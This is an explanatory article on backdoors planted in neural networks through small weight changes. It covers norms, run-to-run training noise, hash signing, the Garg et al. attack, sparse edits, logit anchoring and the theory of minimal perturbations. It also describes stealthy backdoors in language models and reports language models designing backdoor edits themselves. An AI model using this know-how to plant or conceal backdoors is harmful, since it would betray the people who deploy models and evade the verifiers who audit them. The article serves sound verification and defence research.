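# Backdoors planted in neural networks by small changes to the weights

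## Backdoors, weight changes and noise in training

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the network does its task well. Reading the weights rarely reveals what the network will do in a given case, so an attacker can hide a backdoor in them. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern in an image, a phrase in a text or some other condition that the attacker expects to occur. Many security researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

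An attacker who can edit a trained network's weights can plant a backdoor with a very small change. Even without tampering, two runs of the same training recipe usually end with slightly different weights. Anyone certifying a model therefore needs to know whether they can distinguish a planted edit from this normal variation.

The usual example of a backdoor is a misread traffic sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme on finding backdoors. To make a backdoored image classifier, the programme's test team pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, put a small coloured polygon on some of the signs and changed the labels of those pictures. A network trained on the mixture reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads signs that carry the polygon, so it might classify a stop sign as a speed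 limit sign.

A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the output the attacker wanted, and its clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose the classifier labels 970 of 1,000 ordinary signs correctly, and labels 190 of 200 stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. Its clean accuracy is 97% and its attack success rate is 95%. The attacker needs both to be high, because nobody would deploy a classifier that labeled every picture "speed limit", even though its attack success rate would be 100%.

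In some TrojAI models, the polygon worked on only one class of sign, because the test team had also put it on other signs and left their labels correct. A tester who tried the polygon on random signs would measure a low attack success rate and might wrongly clear the model. The opposite mistake was also common. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that mistook the ordinary errors of a badly trained network for backdoors, which is one reason the test team required high clean accuracy. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a clean model makes the same mistake.

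Attackers usually plant backdoors through the training data, as in the sign example. An attacker with access to the weights can instead change them directly.

### The size of a weight change

The weights of a network can be written as one long list of numbers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small language model whose list has 1.61 billion entries. A weight perturbation is the list you get by subtracting each original weight from the corresponding changed weight. Its size can be measured in more than one sensible way.

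The maximum norm is the largest single entry, ignoring the sign. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary distance extended to more than three dimensions. A toy network with four weights is enough to pull the two apart:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | | |
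| Diffuse change | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sparse change | 0 | 0 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A diffuse change moves very many weights by a little each, while a sparse change moves only a few, possibly by a lot. Here the two changes have the same Euclidean norm, but the maximum norm of the sparse change is twice that of the diffuse one.

When four weights each move by the same amount, the Euclidean norm of the change is twice the maximum norm. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of weights, because moving *n* weights by *e* each gives a Euclidean norm of *e* times √*n*. If someone moved every weight of the 1.61-billion-weight model by 0.0001, the maximum norm would be 0.0001 and the Euclidean norm about 4. To reach the same Euclidean norm by changing one weight, they would have to move it by about 4, which would normally be obvious. So a verifier who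 limits only the maximum norm still allows small changes to many weights that add up to a large Euclidean norm, while a limit on the Euclidean norm alone permits a large change to a single weight.

Neither norm measures how much a perturbation changes the network's behaviour. Two perturbations of equal size can have very different effects, because one may point in a direction that barely affects the network's outputs and the other in a direction that an attacker searched for.

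### Why honest runs differ

Run-to-run noise is the difference in weights between repetitions of the same training that nobody has tampered with. Some of it is deliberate, because training usually starts from random weights and takes its examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Reusing the seed removes this randomness on one machine, but not across machines. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a central processor (CPU), an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. In conventional set-ups, the order of the data also changes with the number of chips that share the work.

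The rest comes from arithmetic. Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of nearly every operation. This means that a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, the first sum, 100.4, rounds to 100, and so does the second. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

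A published example shows the effect on real chips. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, took a matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns in which every entry is 0.01, and computed the sum of the squares of all its entries by matrix multiplication. That is 10,000 times 0.0001, so the exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 returned 0.99999905. The software picks a different multiplication routine for each chip, and the routines group the partial sums differently. (The same researchers build backdoors on such gaps between chips.)

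The order in which a GPU adds numbers can vary because it adds them in parallel. The chip splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the split depends on how many computing units it has and how large they are. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained networks on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version and seed and the libraries' deterministic settings switched on, and still got different results. Differences can also come from the design of the hardware, such as the internal number formats of the units that multiply matrices, and *Hawkeye* (2026) separates these from differences caused by the order of operations in software.

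Rounding can also turn an error in the last digit into an error in a more significant one. Srivastava and colleagues add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit numbers and then round the result to 16 bits, a coarser format. One order of addition gives 23.390625 and the other gives 23.375. The true sum lies almost exactly halfway between these two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so a tiny difference in the 32-bit result can change which way it rounds.

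*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that deviations in matrix multiplication on GPUs are correlated with one another, unlike independent draws from a bell curve. The result concerns the outputs of single calculations, not the weights at the end of a training run. Still, it is a warning that a verifier who models honest noise as a bell curve for mathematical convenience is making an assumption that may not hold.

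Training can amplify rounding errors that start near the seventh digit. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured this amplification by removing every other source of noise. They trained a network up to a chosen point, made two copies, slightly changed the weights of one, and continued training both with identical data and random draws. They compared the copies by the Euclidean distance between their weights and by the "barrier", the rise in training loss along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. With a small image classifier, slightly changing a single weight at the start was enough to lead the copies to different solutions. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barrier, so the copies were probably not the same network with its neurons in a different order.

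This sensitivity fades quickly during training. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same nudges just 0.5% of the way through, the barriers were much smaller, and after the halfway point only very large nudges, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. A verifier who repeats a late part of training from saved weights should therefore expect far less noise than one who starts from scratch. This inference is safer for image classifiers, where barrier and distance rose together, than for the fine-tuned language models in the study, where the two had little or no correlation.

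### Three moments of tampering

Someone can change the weights of a model at three moments: before release, in the published file, or in memory while the model runs.

Before release, the trainer or an insider with access to the trainer's machines can plant a backdoor. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns of an insider who alters the model after training ends and before publication. After release, an intruder has several places to swap the file. Google (2025) describes how one team trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and the adapted model then goes into an application, with the files often shared through a public repository. During use, a computer copies the weights from disk into working memory. An attacker can cause a bit flip there, changing one stored binary digit of a weight from 0 to 1 or back, without altering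 the file on disk. Möller and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Li and colleagues that plants a backdoor with one bit flip.

The standard protection for files is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the bytes of a file. Changing any byte produces, for practical purposes, an entirely different hash. A signature also identifies the signer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list with a private key. A recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025.

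This check detects any change made to the file after signing, even to a single bit, regardless of the norm used to measure the change. It cannot detect earlier tampering because the hash depends only on the file's bytes. If the publisher signs a file that already contains a backdoor, every later check of that file will succeed. CoSAI limits the guarantee to the interval between signing and verification, and Google makes its own assurance conditional on a trustworthy training infrastructure. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) likewise note in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. A publisher can also sign statements about the model, for instance that it came from a certain process and certain data, but the signature only shows who made the statement, and the recipient still has to decide whether to believe it.

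Weights are harder to protect by hashing once they are in memory. CoSAI advises checking the file immediately before loading it, which shortens the exposure but doesn't protect the model once it starts running. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that if the main processor computes the hash and then passes the weights to a GPU, an attacker can tamper with them between the check and their use. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend comparing running models with reference hashes at intervals. This would reveal a flipped bit if the check reads the copy in memory while the bit is still flipped.

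To detect tampering before release, the verifier needs evidence about where the weights came from. Several published protocols get it by repeating the declared training and comparing the result. This can expose a departure from the declared recipe, such as undisclosed data or an edit to the weights after the last training step. But if the declared data already contain poisoned examples, the repeated training produces the same backdoor and the comparison succeeds. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models of up to 13 billion weights.

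Noise between training runs rules out the cleanest way to check a repeated run, which is to compare hashes, because one different digit in one weight changes the whole hash. Runs can match exactly if the trainer plans for it. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, random draw and batch of data for their model, so that an auditor can replay any training step on different hardware and get the same hash. Training cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software.

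Without such preparation, the verifier has to measure the distance between the reported weights and those from the repeated training. This distance is the reproduction error, and the largest error that the verifier accepts as honest is the tolerance. If the tolerance is smaller than the run-to-run noise, the verifier will accuse honest trainers. With a larger tolerance, the verifier will also accept any planted perturbation that, together with the noise, stays below it.

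## The 2020 experiment with small changes spread over the weights

In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), Garg, Kumar, Goel and Liang asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in a trained network by changing its weights very slightly. They took the idea from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so little that a person sees no difference, but the network gives a different answer. Earlier work had applied this idea only to inputs, so Garg and colleagues called their version an adversarial weight perturbation.

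The term "adversarial weight perturbation" also refers to a way of making networks more robust, as in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022), in *Dormant Neural Trojans*, use it for a weight change that creates a backdoor, but note that other researchers had introduced it for the robustness method.

Garg and colleagues assumed an attacker who downloads a public model, alters it, and then either posts it on a lookalike website or breaks into the server that hosts the original. Anyone who checked the model against a signed hash would detect the swap. The attacker also needs the model's training data, which is a strong requirement. Garg and colleagues left the case without that data to future work.

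### The loss and the limit

The attack is a second round of training that starts from the original network. Every training example appears twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger added. The training minimises a loss with two parts:

- On an input with the trigger, the loss is the cross-entropy between the new network's answer and the label the attacker wants.
- On an input without the trigger, the loss is λ times the cross-entropy between the new network's answer and the original network's answer.

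Cross-entropy grows as the network gives less probability to the desired answer. The factor λ sets how much the attacker cares about ordinary inputs. Garg and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 on one text classifier. As λ rose, clean accuracy approached the original network's and the attack success rate fell. They then used λ = 1 for their main results.

The second part rewards the new network for copying the original's answers, including its mistakes, rather than for being correct. No test on ordinary inputs could distinguish a perfect copy from the original. However, Garg and colleagues reported only accuracy, and two networks can have equal accuracy while getting different inputs wrong. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, measured how closely the two networks' errors match. They fine-tuned a clean CIFAR-10 image classifier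 on poisoned data, using 640 images. Accuracy fell from 94.72% to 93.58%, but the correlation between the two networks' patterns of right and wrong answers was only 0.70. When they added a penalty for any change in the class scores on clean inputs, the correlation rose to 0.86. A verifier who still has the original network can therefore learn more by comparing the two networks' individual answers than by comparing their accuracies.

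The loss alone does not keep the weights close to their original values, so Garg and colleagues let each weight move by at most ε. Whenever a training step carried a weight further than that, they moved it back to the edge of the allowed range. This method, projected gradient descent, is also a standard way to make adversarial examples. The limit ε caps the maximum norm of the weight perturbation, and the Euclidean norm has no separate limit.

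### Results on text

The first tests used three collections of English text: film reviews to sort into positive and negative, sentences to sort into subjective and objective, and phrases to sort by the polarity of the opinion they express. For each collection, Garg and colleagues attacked two classifiers, a convolutional network that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time and an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. The trigger was the word "trigger" at the start of the text, and the attacker wanted the classifier to assign any text with the trigger to the positive class.

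They computed the attack success rate over all test inputs, including those that already belonged to the target class. A two-class network with no backdoor therefore scores around 50%. At ε = 0.001, the six attacked classifiers scored between 52% and 59%, so the attack had little effect. At ε = 0.01, they scored between 92% and 100%.

The effect on clean accuracy varied. At ε = 0.01, the convolutional network fell from 79.96% to 75.77% on film reviews, but both classifiers improved slightly on the subjectivity task. Garg and colleagues suggest that the extra copies of target-class examples in the training data may have helped there. Surprisingly, a tighter limit often reduced accuracy more. On film reviews, the convolutional network's accuracy was 72.76% at ε = 0.005 but 78.87% at ε = 0.1. They hypothesize that when the weights can change very little, most of the change goes toward the backdoor,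 while a looser limit allows training to find weights that serve both purposes.

### Results on images

The image tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Garg and colleagues attacked ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, with 20, 32 and 56 layers. The trigger was a black square of 5 × 5 pixels in the lower right corner, and the target class was "dog". A tenth of the test images already show dogs, so the baseline for attack success is about 10%.

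These are the results for ResNet-32. The last two columns give the norm of the perturbation as a percentage of the same norm of the original weights.

| Limit ε | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Change, maximum norm | Change, Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 92.34% | | | |
| 0.002 | 88.25% | 36.78% | 0.11% | 2.24% |
| 0.005 | 90.43% | 99.42% | 0.27% | 4.80% |
| 0.01 | 91.48% | 99.96% | 0.55% | 7.56% |
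| 0.02 | 91.52% | 99.95% | 1.10% | 9.45% |
| No limit | 91.82% | 99.99% | 2.75% | 10.33% |

At ε = 0.005 the backdoor works almost every time. Clean accuracy drops by 1.91 percentage points, so the altered network makes 957 errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, up from 766. Someone who knew the original's accuracy would probably notice that errors had risen by a quarter, but the network would look like an ordinary classifier to anyone who had only the altered file.

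The same change amounts to 0.27% in the maximum norm and 4.80% in the other norm. The 0.27% figure understates how much a typical weight changed relative to its size, because it compares the largest change with the largest weight. If 0.005 is 0.27% of the largest weight, that weight must be about 1.8, and most weights are far smaller. Garg and colleagues also report that the absolute changes, added up over the whole network, came to 6.59% of the summed sizes of the weights. Since no weight moved by more than 0.005, the average size of a weight can be no larger than about 0.076.

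The bottom row of the table also shows this. Compared with training under no limit, the limit of 0.005 cut the change by a factor of ten in the maximum norm but only by about half in the Euclidean norm, so it mainly spread the change more evenly over the weights. Whether a Euclidean change of nearly 5% looks suspicious depends on how much the weights from honest training runs differ, which Garg and colleagues did not measure.

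The attack weakens when the weights can change only very slightly. At ε = 0.002, the tightest limit, the success rate was 18% on ResNet-20, 37% on ResNet-32 and 75% on ResNet-56. The backdoor had nearly vanished on ResNet-20, yet clean accuracy still fell from 91.48% to 86.82%. For all three networks, this limit gave the weakest backdoor and the largest loss of accuracy, which makes it a poor choice for an attacker trying to stay hidden.

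Garg and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are more vulnerable when the limit on the change to each weight is small. One possible reason is that a deeper network has more weights, so the same limit per weight allows a change with a larger Euclidean norm. This is consistent with the figures at ε = 0.002, where the relative Euclidean change was 1.76% on ResNet-20 and 2.90% on ResNet-56. If so, a limit per weight that keeps a small network safe would not protect a much larger one. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from three networks of one family, with a single figure for each setting and no indication of how much the results vary between attempts.

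### Could the change hide among rounding errors?

Garg and colleagues gave a second reason to worry about small changes. Storing a model's weights with fewer digits to make it faster alters them slightly, and moving the model to other hardware or software can do the same. They argued that a planted change could go unnoticed among these rounding errors, but they did not test this experimentally.

Their one example is a weight of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which they say shifts by about 33% when it passes from a 16-bit device to an 8-bit one. That shift is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, while the ResNet attack needed a limit of about 0.005, a million times larger. The example shows that rounding can be large relative to a tiny weight, but this doesn't help an attacker who has to move ordinary weights by thousandths.

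The comparison depends on the storage format. Rounding a weight of 0.05 to the usual 32-bit format moves it by at most two billionths. Rounding it to 16-bit half precision moves it by at most 0.000015, still about 300 times less than the attacker's limit. The argument has some force for eight-bit storage. If 255 evenly spaced values have to cover all the weights from −1.8 to 1.8, neighbouring values are about 0.014 apart, and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.007, more than the attack on ResNet-32 required. Finer schemes that give each layer its own spacing usually produce smaller errors.

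Even with 8-bit storage, rounding hides the perturbation poorly if the verifier has the original weights. Ordinary rounding follows a fixed rule, so the verifier can convert the original in the same way and should get exactly the same numbers if the weights were not otherwise changed. The backdoor would also have to survive the conversion, which Garg and colleagues did not test. Their suggestion is most convincing when the verifier has only the converted file, but that verifier has no original to compare it with and could not measure the perturbation whether or not rounding concealed it. Run-to-run noise could hide the perturbation better, because training amplifies rounding errors and no simple rule predicts the result.

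Zhang and colleagues later tested a related conjecture, that backdoors close to the original weights are harder to detect. They compared a backdoored ResNet-34 trained from scratch, at a Euclidean distance of 44 from the clean network, with backdoored networks fine-tuned from the clean one, which were normally about 1 to 2 away. Fine-tuning tends to stop nearby because the clean network needs only a small correction to learn the trigger. One detector, which flags networks that label random noise with unusual confidence, caught the distant network but missed the nearby ones. Further training on 2,000 images removed the backdoor completely from the distant network but only partly from an ordinary nearby one. A stronger repair method, which uses a second clean network as a teacher, removed nearly all of it in every case.

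These results support the conjecture as it applies to tests of behaviour. They don't bear on the argument about rounding, because none of the detectors compared the weights with those of the clean model.

Small, diffuse changes may also be fragile. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) argue that a defender can remove small changes by fine-tuning or by adding random noise to the weights, and can detect large ones by inspecting how the weights are distributed. In an appendix, they state that backdoors like those of Garg and colleagues do not survive added noise. But the accompanying experiment tests only their own backdoors, which do survive it, with success rates of at least 98% when the noise has reduced the model's accuracy by 5%. The statement about diffuse backdoors is plausible but not obvious, because random noise rarely points in the direction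 that the attacker searched for. Noise with the same Euclidean norm as the planted change would not necessarily cancel it.

### More concentrated edits from the same period

Other researchers of those years also edited trained networks, but changed fewer weights. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, attacked a face recognition system based on ResNet-50 to make it accept one particular impostor as one particular enrolled person, so the impostor's own face was the trigger. They used a random search that changed 1% of the weights in the first layer at a time and kept the changes that let the impostor in more often without much loss of accuracy elsewhere. In the standard design that layer has 9,408 weights, so each trial changed about 94 of the more than 20 million weights in the network. A single weight could change by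 as much as the largest weight in the layer.

The search was slow and unreliable. Dumford and Scheirer tried 150 pairs of impostor and target, with 300 to 400 trials for each. In 15% of the pairs, the altered network accepted the impostor at least 40% of the time, while its accuracy on other faces stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. In another 23%, it accepted the impostor at least 15% but less than 40% of the time. Unlike Garg and colleagues, they used no gradients and did not need the original training data, although they needed face images to score each trial. They proposed regular hash checks of the model file as a defence, but noted that an intruder with enough control of the machine could show the checker an untouched copy.

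Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a narrow path through the network, often a single channel wide, with a tiny network that responds only to the trigger. They cut its links to the rest of the model and connected its output to the target class. On VGG-16, another image classifier, the path took up less than 0.05% of the model's capacity. The median attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.24 percentage points. MobileNet-V2, a smaller network with less spare capacity, lost 9.37 points. The attacker needs to know the network's design but not the values of its weights. The attack limits how many weights change but not how far they move, which is nearly the opposite of the rule that Garg and colleagues used.

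Hong and colleagues fall between these extremes. They picked 3% to 10% of the neurons in each layer and adjusted the weights around them by hand-designed rules, so that the neurons fired mainly when the trigger was present. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points at most. To avoid outliers, they kept every altered weight below the largest weight already in its layer. Histograms of the altered weights then looked normal, and they report that even a defender with a clean model would have trouble seeing a difference between the distributions. But a histogram omits the position of each weight, and a defender who subtracted the clean weights from the altered ones would see exactly which had changed.

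The attack of Garg and colleagues was diffuse by comparison, but not equally so in every network, since a cap on the change to each weight allows a diffuse change without requiring one. The difference shows in their relative figures for the summed absolute change and the Euclidean change. For ResNet-32 at ε = 0.005, the summed change is larger, 6.59% against 4.80%, which means that the perturbation was spread more evenly than the weights themselves. For the convolutional text classifier on film reviews at ε = 0.01, the summed change is only 0.16% and the Euclidean change 0.54%, as one would expect if less than a tenth of the weights accounted for nearly all the change.

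A sparse change can be as small overall as one spread over nearly all the weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a method that alters only a tiny fraction of the weights produced a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 1.45, compared with 1.51 for ordinary fine-tuning, which alters nearly all of them. Both backdoors worked about 98% of the time.

*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a general move from poisoning data to editing the weights of finished language models. One such method, BadEdit, needs only about 15 examples, according to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). By November 2026, language models could design the edits themselves. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), Wang, Lu and Li gave GPT-6 Astra the weights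 of other networks and a description of the backdoor they wanted, but no task data and no way to run the networks. It changed six weights in a small digit classifier and 0.75% of the weights in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and both backdoors worked on every triggered test image. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues let a cheaper model, DeepSeek Flash, test its edits while it worked. It planted backdoors in three small language models at an average cost of $1.74. Some of its edits were dense, but one changed only 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

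## Why a backdoored model can lie close to a clean one

Garg and colleagues capped the weight changes to keep the backdoored network near the original. Even without the cap, the weights of their ResNet-32 changed by only about 10% in the Euclidean norm. Zhang and colleagues found that such closeness is normal. When they fine-tuned with no limit on the weights, the backdoored network ended at a Euclidean distance of about 1.5 to 2 from the clean one, whereas a network trained from random weights ended at a distance of 44.

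Most of that distance of 44 probably has nothing to do with the backdoor, because two clean networks trained from different random weights also tend to end up far apart. When Zhang and colleagues penalized distance from the clean network, training from random weights ended only 1.4 away from it, and the backdoor still worked on 97.89% of triggered images. So backdoored networks exist both near the clean one and far from it, and without a penalty the starting weights largely determine which kind training produces.

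The proposed explanation relies on two earlier results about training. The time training takes to reach a set of weights with low loss grows exponentially with the distance to it, and the time it takes to leave grows exponentially with how much the loss must rise on the way out. Fine-tuning therefore reaches a nearby backdoored solution early and rarely leaves it.

### How far the weights have to move

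This argument works only if there is a backdoored solution near the clean weights. At the clean weights, the loss on ordinary data is at a low point, so its slope is zero. The loss on triggered data is high there and slopes down in some direction. When the attacker trains on both kinds of data, the weights move down that slope until the rising loss on ordinary data stops them. Zhang and colleagues solved for the point where the two slopes cancel:

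δ ≈ −η H⁻¹ g

Here δ is the weight perturbation, and η is the poisoning ratio, the number of triggered examples divided by the number of clean ones. The gradient g lists the slope of the triggered loss for each weight, measured at the clean weights. The Hessian H is a table of the clean loss's curvature, or how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. For a single weight, if the poisoning ratio is 0.1, the slope −2 and the curvature 4, the weight moves by 0.1 × 2 / 4 = 0.05. With a curvature of 0.4, it moves by 0.5, because the clean loss rises more slowly.

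The attacker can raise the poisoning ratio until the backdoor works. If that requires the triggered loss to fall by D, the weights need to move no further than about D / (‖g‖ cos φ), where g is the gradient of the triggered loss, H is the Hessian of the clean loss, and φ is the angle between g and H⁻¹g. This distance is short if the triggered loss is steep and φ is small enough that the curvature of the clean loss barely turns the weights away from the steepest path. For example, if D is 2 and ‖g‖ is 10, the distance is 0.2 when cos φ is 1 and 2 when cos φ is 0.1.

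Zhang and colleagues worked out when a backdoored model can lie close to a clean one for logistic regression, a very simple classifier. The trigger has to be strong and use features that barely vary in ordinary data, such as a blank corner of a picture or a rare word. If a corner is always blank, the weights applied to it have almost no effect on ordinary pictures, so changing them barely reduces accuracy on those pictures. Common triggers such as a small patch in the corner already meet both conditions.

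The formula is more useful as an explanation than as a way to calculate distances. It leaves out terms that are negligible only for small perturbations, yet the experiments used a poisoning ratio of 50%, which is a large perturbation. It also needs the inverse of H, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the Hessians of deep networks have no inverse. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the distances the formula predicts with those they measured.

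There is some independent support for using it anyway. Influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without one of its training examples, combine the inverse Hessian and a gradient in the same way. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, note that the usual derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which is unrealistic for deep networks. They show, without this assumption, that influence functions also approximate the result of following an example's effect through every step of a long, random training run.

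### Equal accuracy without equal answers

Zhang and colleagues treat equal accuracy and equal answers to individual inputs as two separate properties, which they call global and instance-wise consistency. Their penalty on changed class scores, logit anchoring, aims at the second. For every clean input, it adds up the squared differences between the old and the new score of each class ("logit" is the usual name for such a score). These are the CIFAR-10 results with and without it, where the original network's accuracy was 94.72%:

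| Training data | Anchoring | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Correlation with the original's right and wrong answers | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 images | No | 93.58% | 97.63% | 0.697 | 1.51 |
| 640 images | Yes | 94.41% | 97.28% | 0.859 | 1.33 |
| Full set | No | 94.79% | 99.35% | 0.739 | 2.11 |
| Full set | Yes | 94.93% | 99.32% | 0.822 | 2.23 |

With the full training set and no anchoring, the backdoored network classified seven more images correctly out of 10,000 than the original did. Comparing accuracies alone would show only that gain, but a correlation of 0.739 implies that the backdoored network got about 126 images wrong that the original had right, and about 133 right that the original had wrong. With anchoring, these numbers fall to about 77 and 98. Whether the 259 changes without anchoring would look suspicious depends on how many results an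 extra round of fine-tuning without a backdoor would change, which Zhang and colleagues did not report.

Keeping the answers the same is also a different goal from keeping the weights close. In the 640-image setting, directly penalizing the distance between weights cut it from 1.51 to 0.88 but raised the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.73. Anchoring reduced the distance much less but raised the correlation much more. With the full training set, the anchored network was slightly further away than the ordinary one. Two verifiers could therefore disagree about which network changed more if one measured weights and the other compared answers.

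Anchoring helps less when the attacker has very little data. On film reviews, with only 64 sentences available, clean accuracy averaged 79.70% over five attempts without anchoring and 89.38% with it. The original network scored 93.59%, so anyone who knew that figure would probably notice either drop.

Zhang and colleagues also found anchored backdoors harder to detect and remove. One detector they used searches for a single small pattern that pushes many different images into the same class. The anchored backdoor was the hardest to detect this way, followed by the ordinary fine-tuned one and then the one trained from scratch. Further training on 2,000 clean images partly removed the ordinary fine-tuned backdoor but failed to remove the anchored one.

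These tests used the defences of 2021, and newer ones look more closely at the weights. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 12 attacks against 17 defences. The attacks used various methods to hide the trigger or the traces it leaves in the network's internal features, but defences that examine the weights easily mitigated them. Xu and colleagues found that these attacks concentrate the backdoor in a few conspicuous neurons. They then built an attack that spreads the backdoor through the network by repeatedly pruning such neurons during training, and it resisted the defences much better. Staying close to the clean weights is therefore not enough to hide a backdoor, because the way the change is distributed over the neurons also matters.

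### The smallest change to one layer

Zhang and colleagues' formula describes where training tends to go. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) ask what the smallest change to the weights is that gives the network a chosen new output, a question that doesn't depend on the training method.

When only one layer is edited, the smallest weight change that produces the attacker's chosen scores can be calculated exactly. The attacker starts from those scores and works backwards through the later layers to find what the edited layer would have to output. Let M be that output minus the layer's current output. If R holds the inputs that reach the layer, one column per example, the change ΔW has to satisfy ΔW R = M. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is ΔW = M R⁺, where R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R, a substitute for the inverse that exists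 for any matrix. Any other solution adds a part that has no effect on the examples in R. That part is at right angles to M R⁺, so adding it increases the norm.

This result relies on working backwards through the later layers, so they must be locally invertible, at least near the current output. Pooling layers, which reduce several values to their maximum or average, violate this requirement, and so can ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. The method can sometimes still find a change that works in such networks, but a smaller one may exist. There is no exact formula for changing several layers at once, although Evans and Tanner prove that allowing changes to more layers never increases the minimum change needed. The formula also minimises the change for only one chosen set of scores. An attacker who only wants a different class to score highest can choose from many sets, and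 some may require a smaller change.

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. They trained one layer at a time to flip the class of a single point. Every change that succeeded was larger than the calculated minimum, and the closest came within 7% of it.

Evans and Tanner also prove a lower bound on the size of the weight change, which holds for any architecture and for changes to any number of layers. To make another class win, the attacker has to close the margin γ between the top score and the runner-up. The smallest change in the scores that does this lowers the top one by γ/2 and raises the other by γ/2, which moves the list of scores by γ/√2. The Lipschitz constant L is the most the scores can move per unit of change in the weights, so the Euclidean norm of the weight change must be at least γ / (√2 L). For a deep network,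 Evans and Tanner estimated L at the current weights, but a strict guarantee would need the largest value of L anywhere between the old weights and the new ones.

In the last layer, L is the Euclidean length of the feature vector that the layer receives. For example, a classifier that turns 512 features into scores for 10 classes has 5,120 weights in its last layer. If the feature vector for one picture has length 20 and the margin is 10, flipping the answer requires a weight change of at least 10 / (1.414 × 20) = 0.354.

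Each class has its own row of 512 weights, and its score is the sum of those weights multiplied by the features. If the feature vector has length 20, adding 0.0125 times the features to the runner-up's row raises its score by 0.0125 × 20² = 5. Subtracting the same amount from the top class's row lowers that score by 5. This ties two scores that were 10 apart, and a slightly larger change flips the answer. The change has length 0.25 in each row and 0.354 across both. If the 512 features are about equal in size, no single weight moves by more than about 0.011.

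### The same size in a random direction

A random change with the same Euclidean norm of 0.354 typically moves the margin by only about 0.14. The possible changes to this layer form a space of 5,120 dimensions, and only one direction in it has the full effect on this picture's margin. A random change typically has only 1/√5,120, or about 1/72, of its length along any given direction. A random change would therefore need to be about 72 times as long, with a norm of about 25, to move the margin by 10.

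The gap grows with the square root of the number of weights. In a model with 1.61 billion weights, the factor for a random change to all of them would be about 40,000, as long as the scores respond roughly in proportion to the change. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*. For a small perturbation of fixed Euclidean norm, the worst direction raises the loss in proportion to the norm. A random direction raises it on average only in proportion to the norm squared, which is far less.

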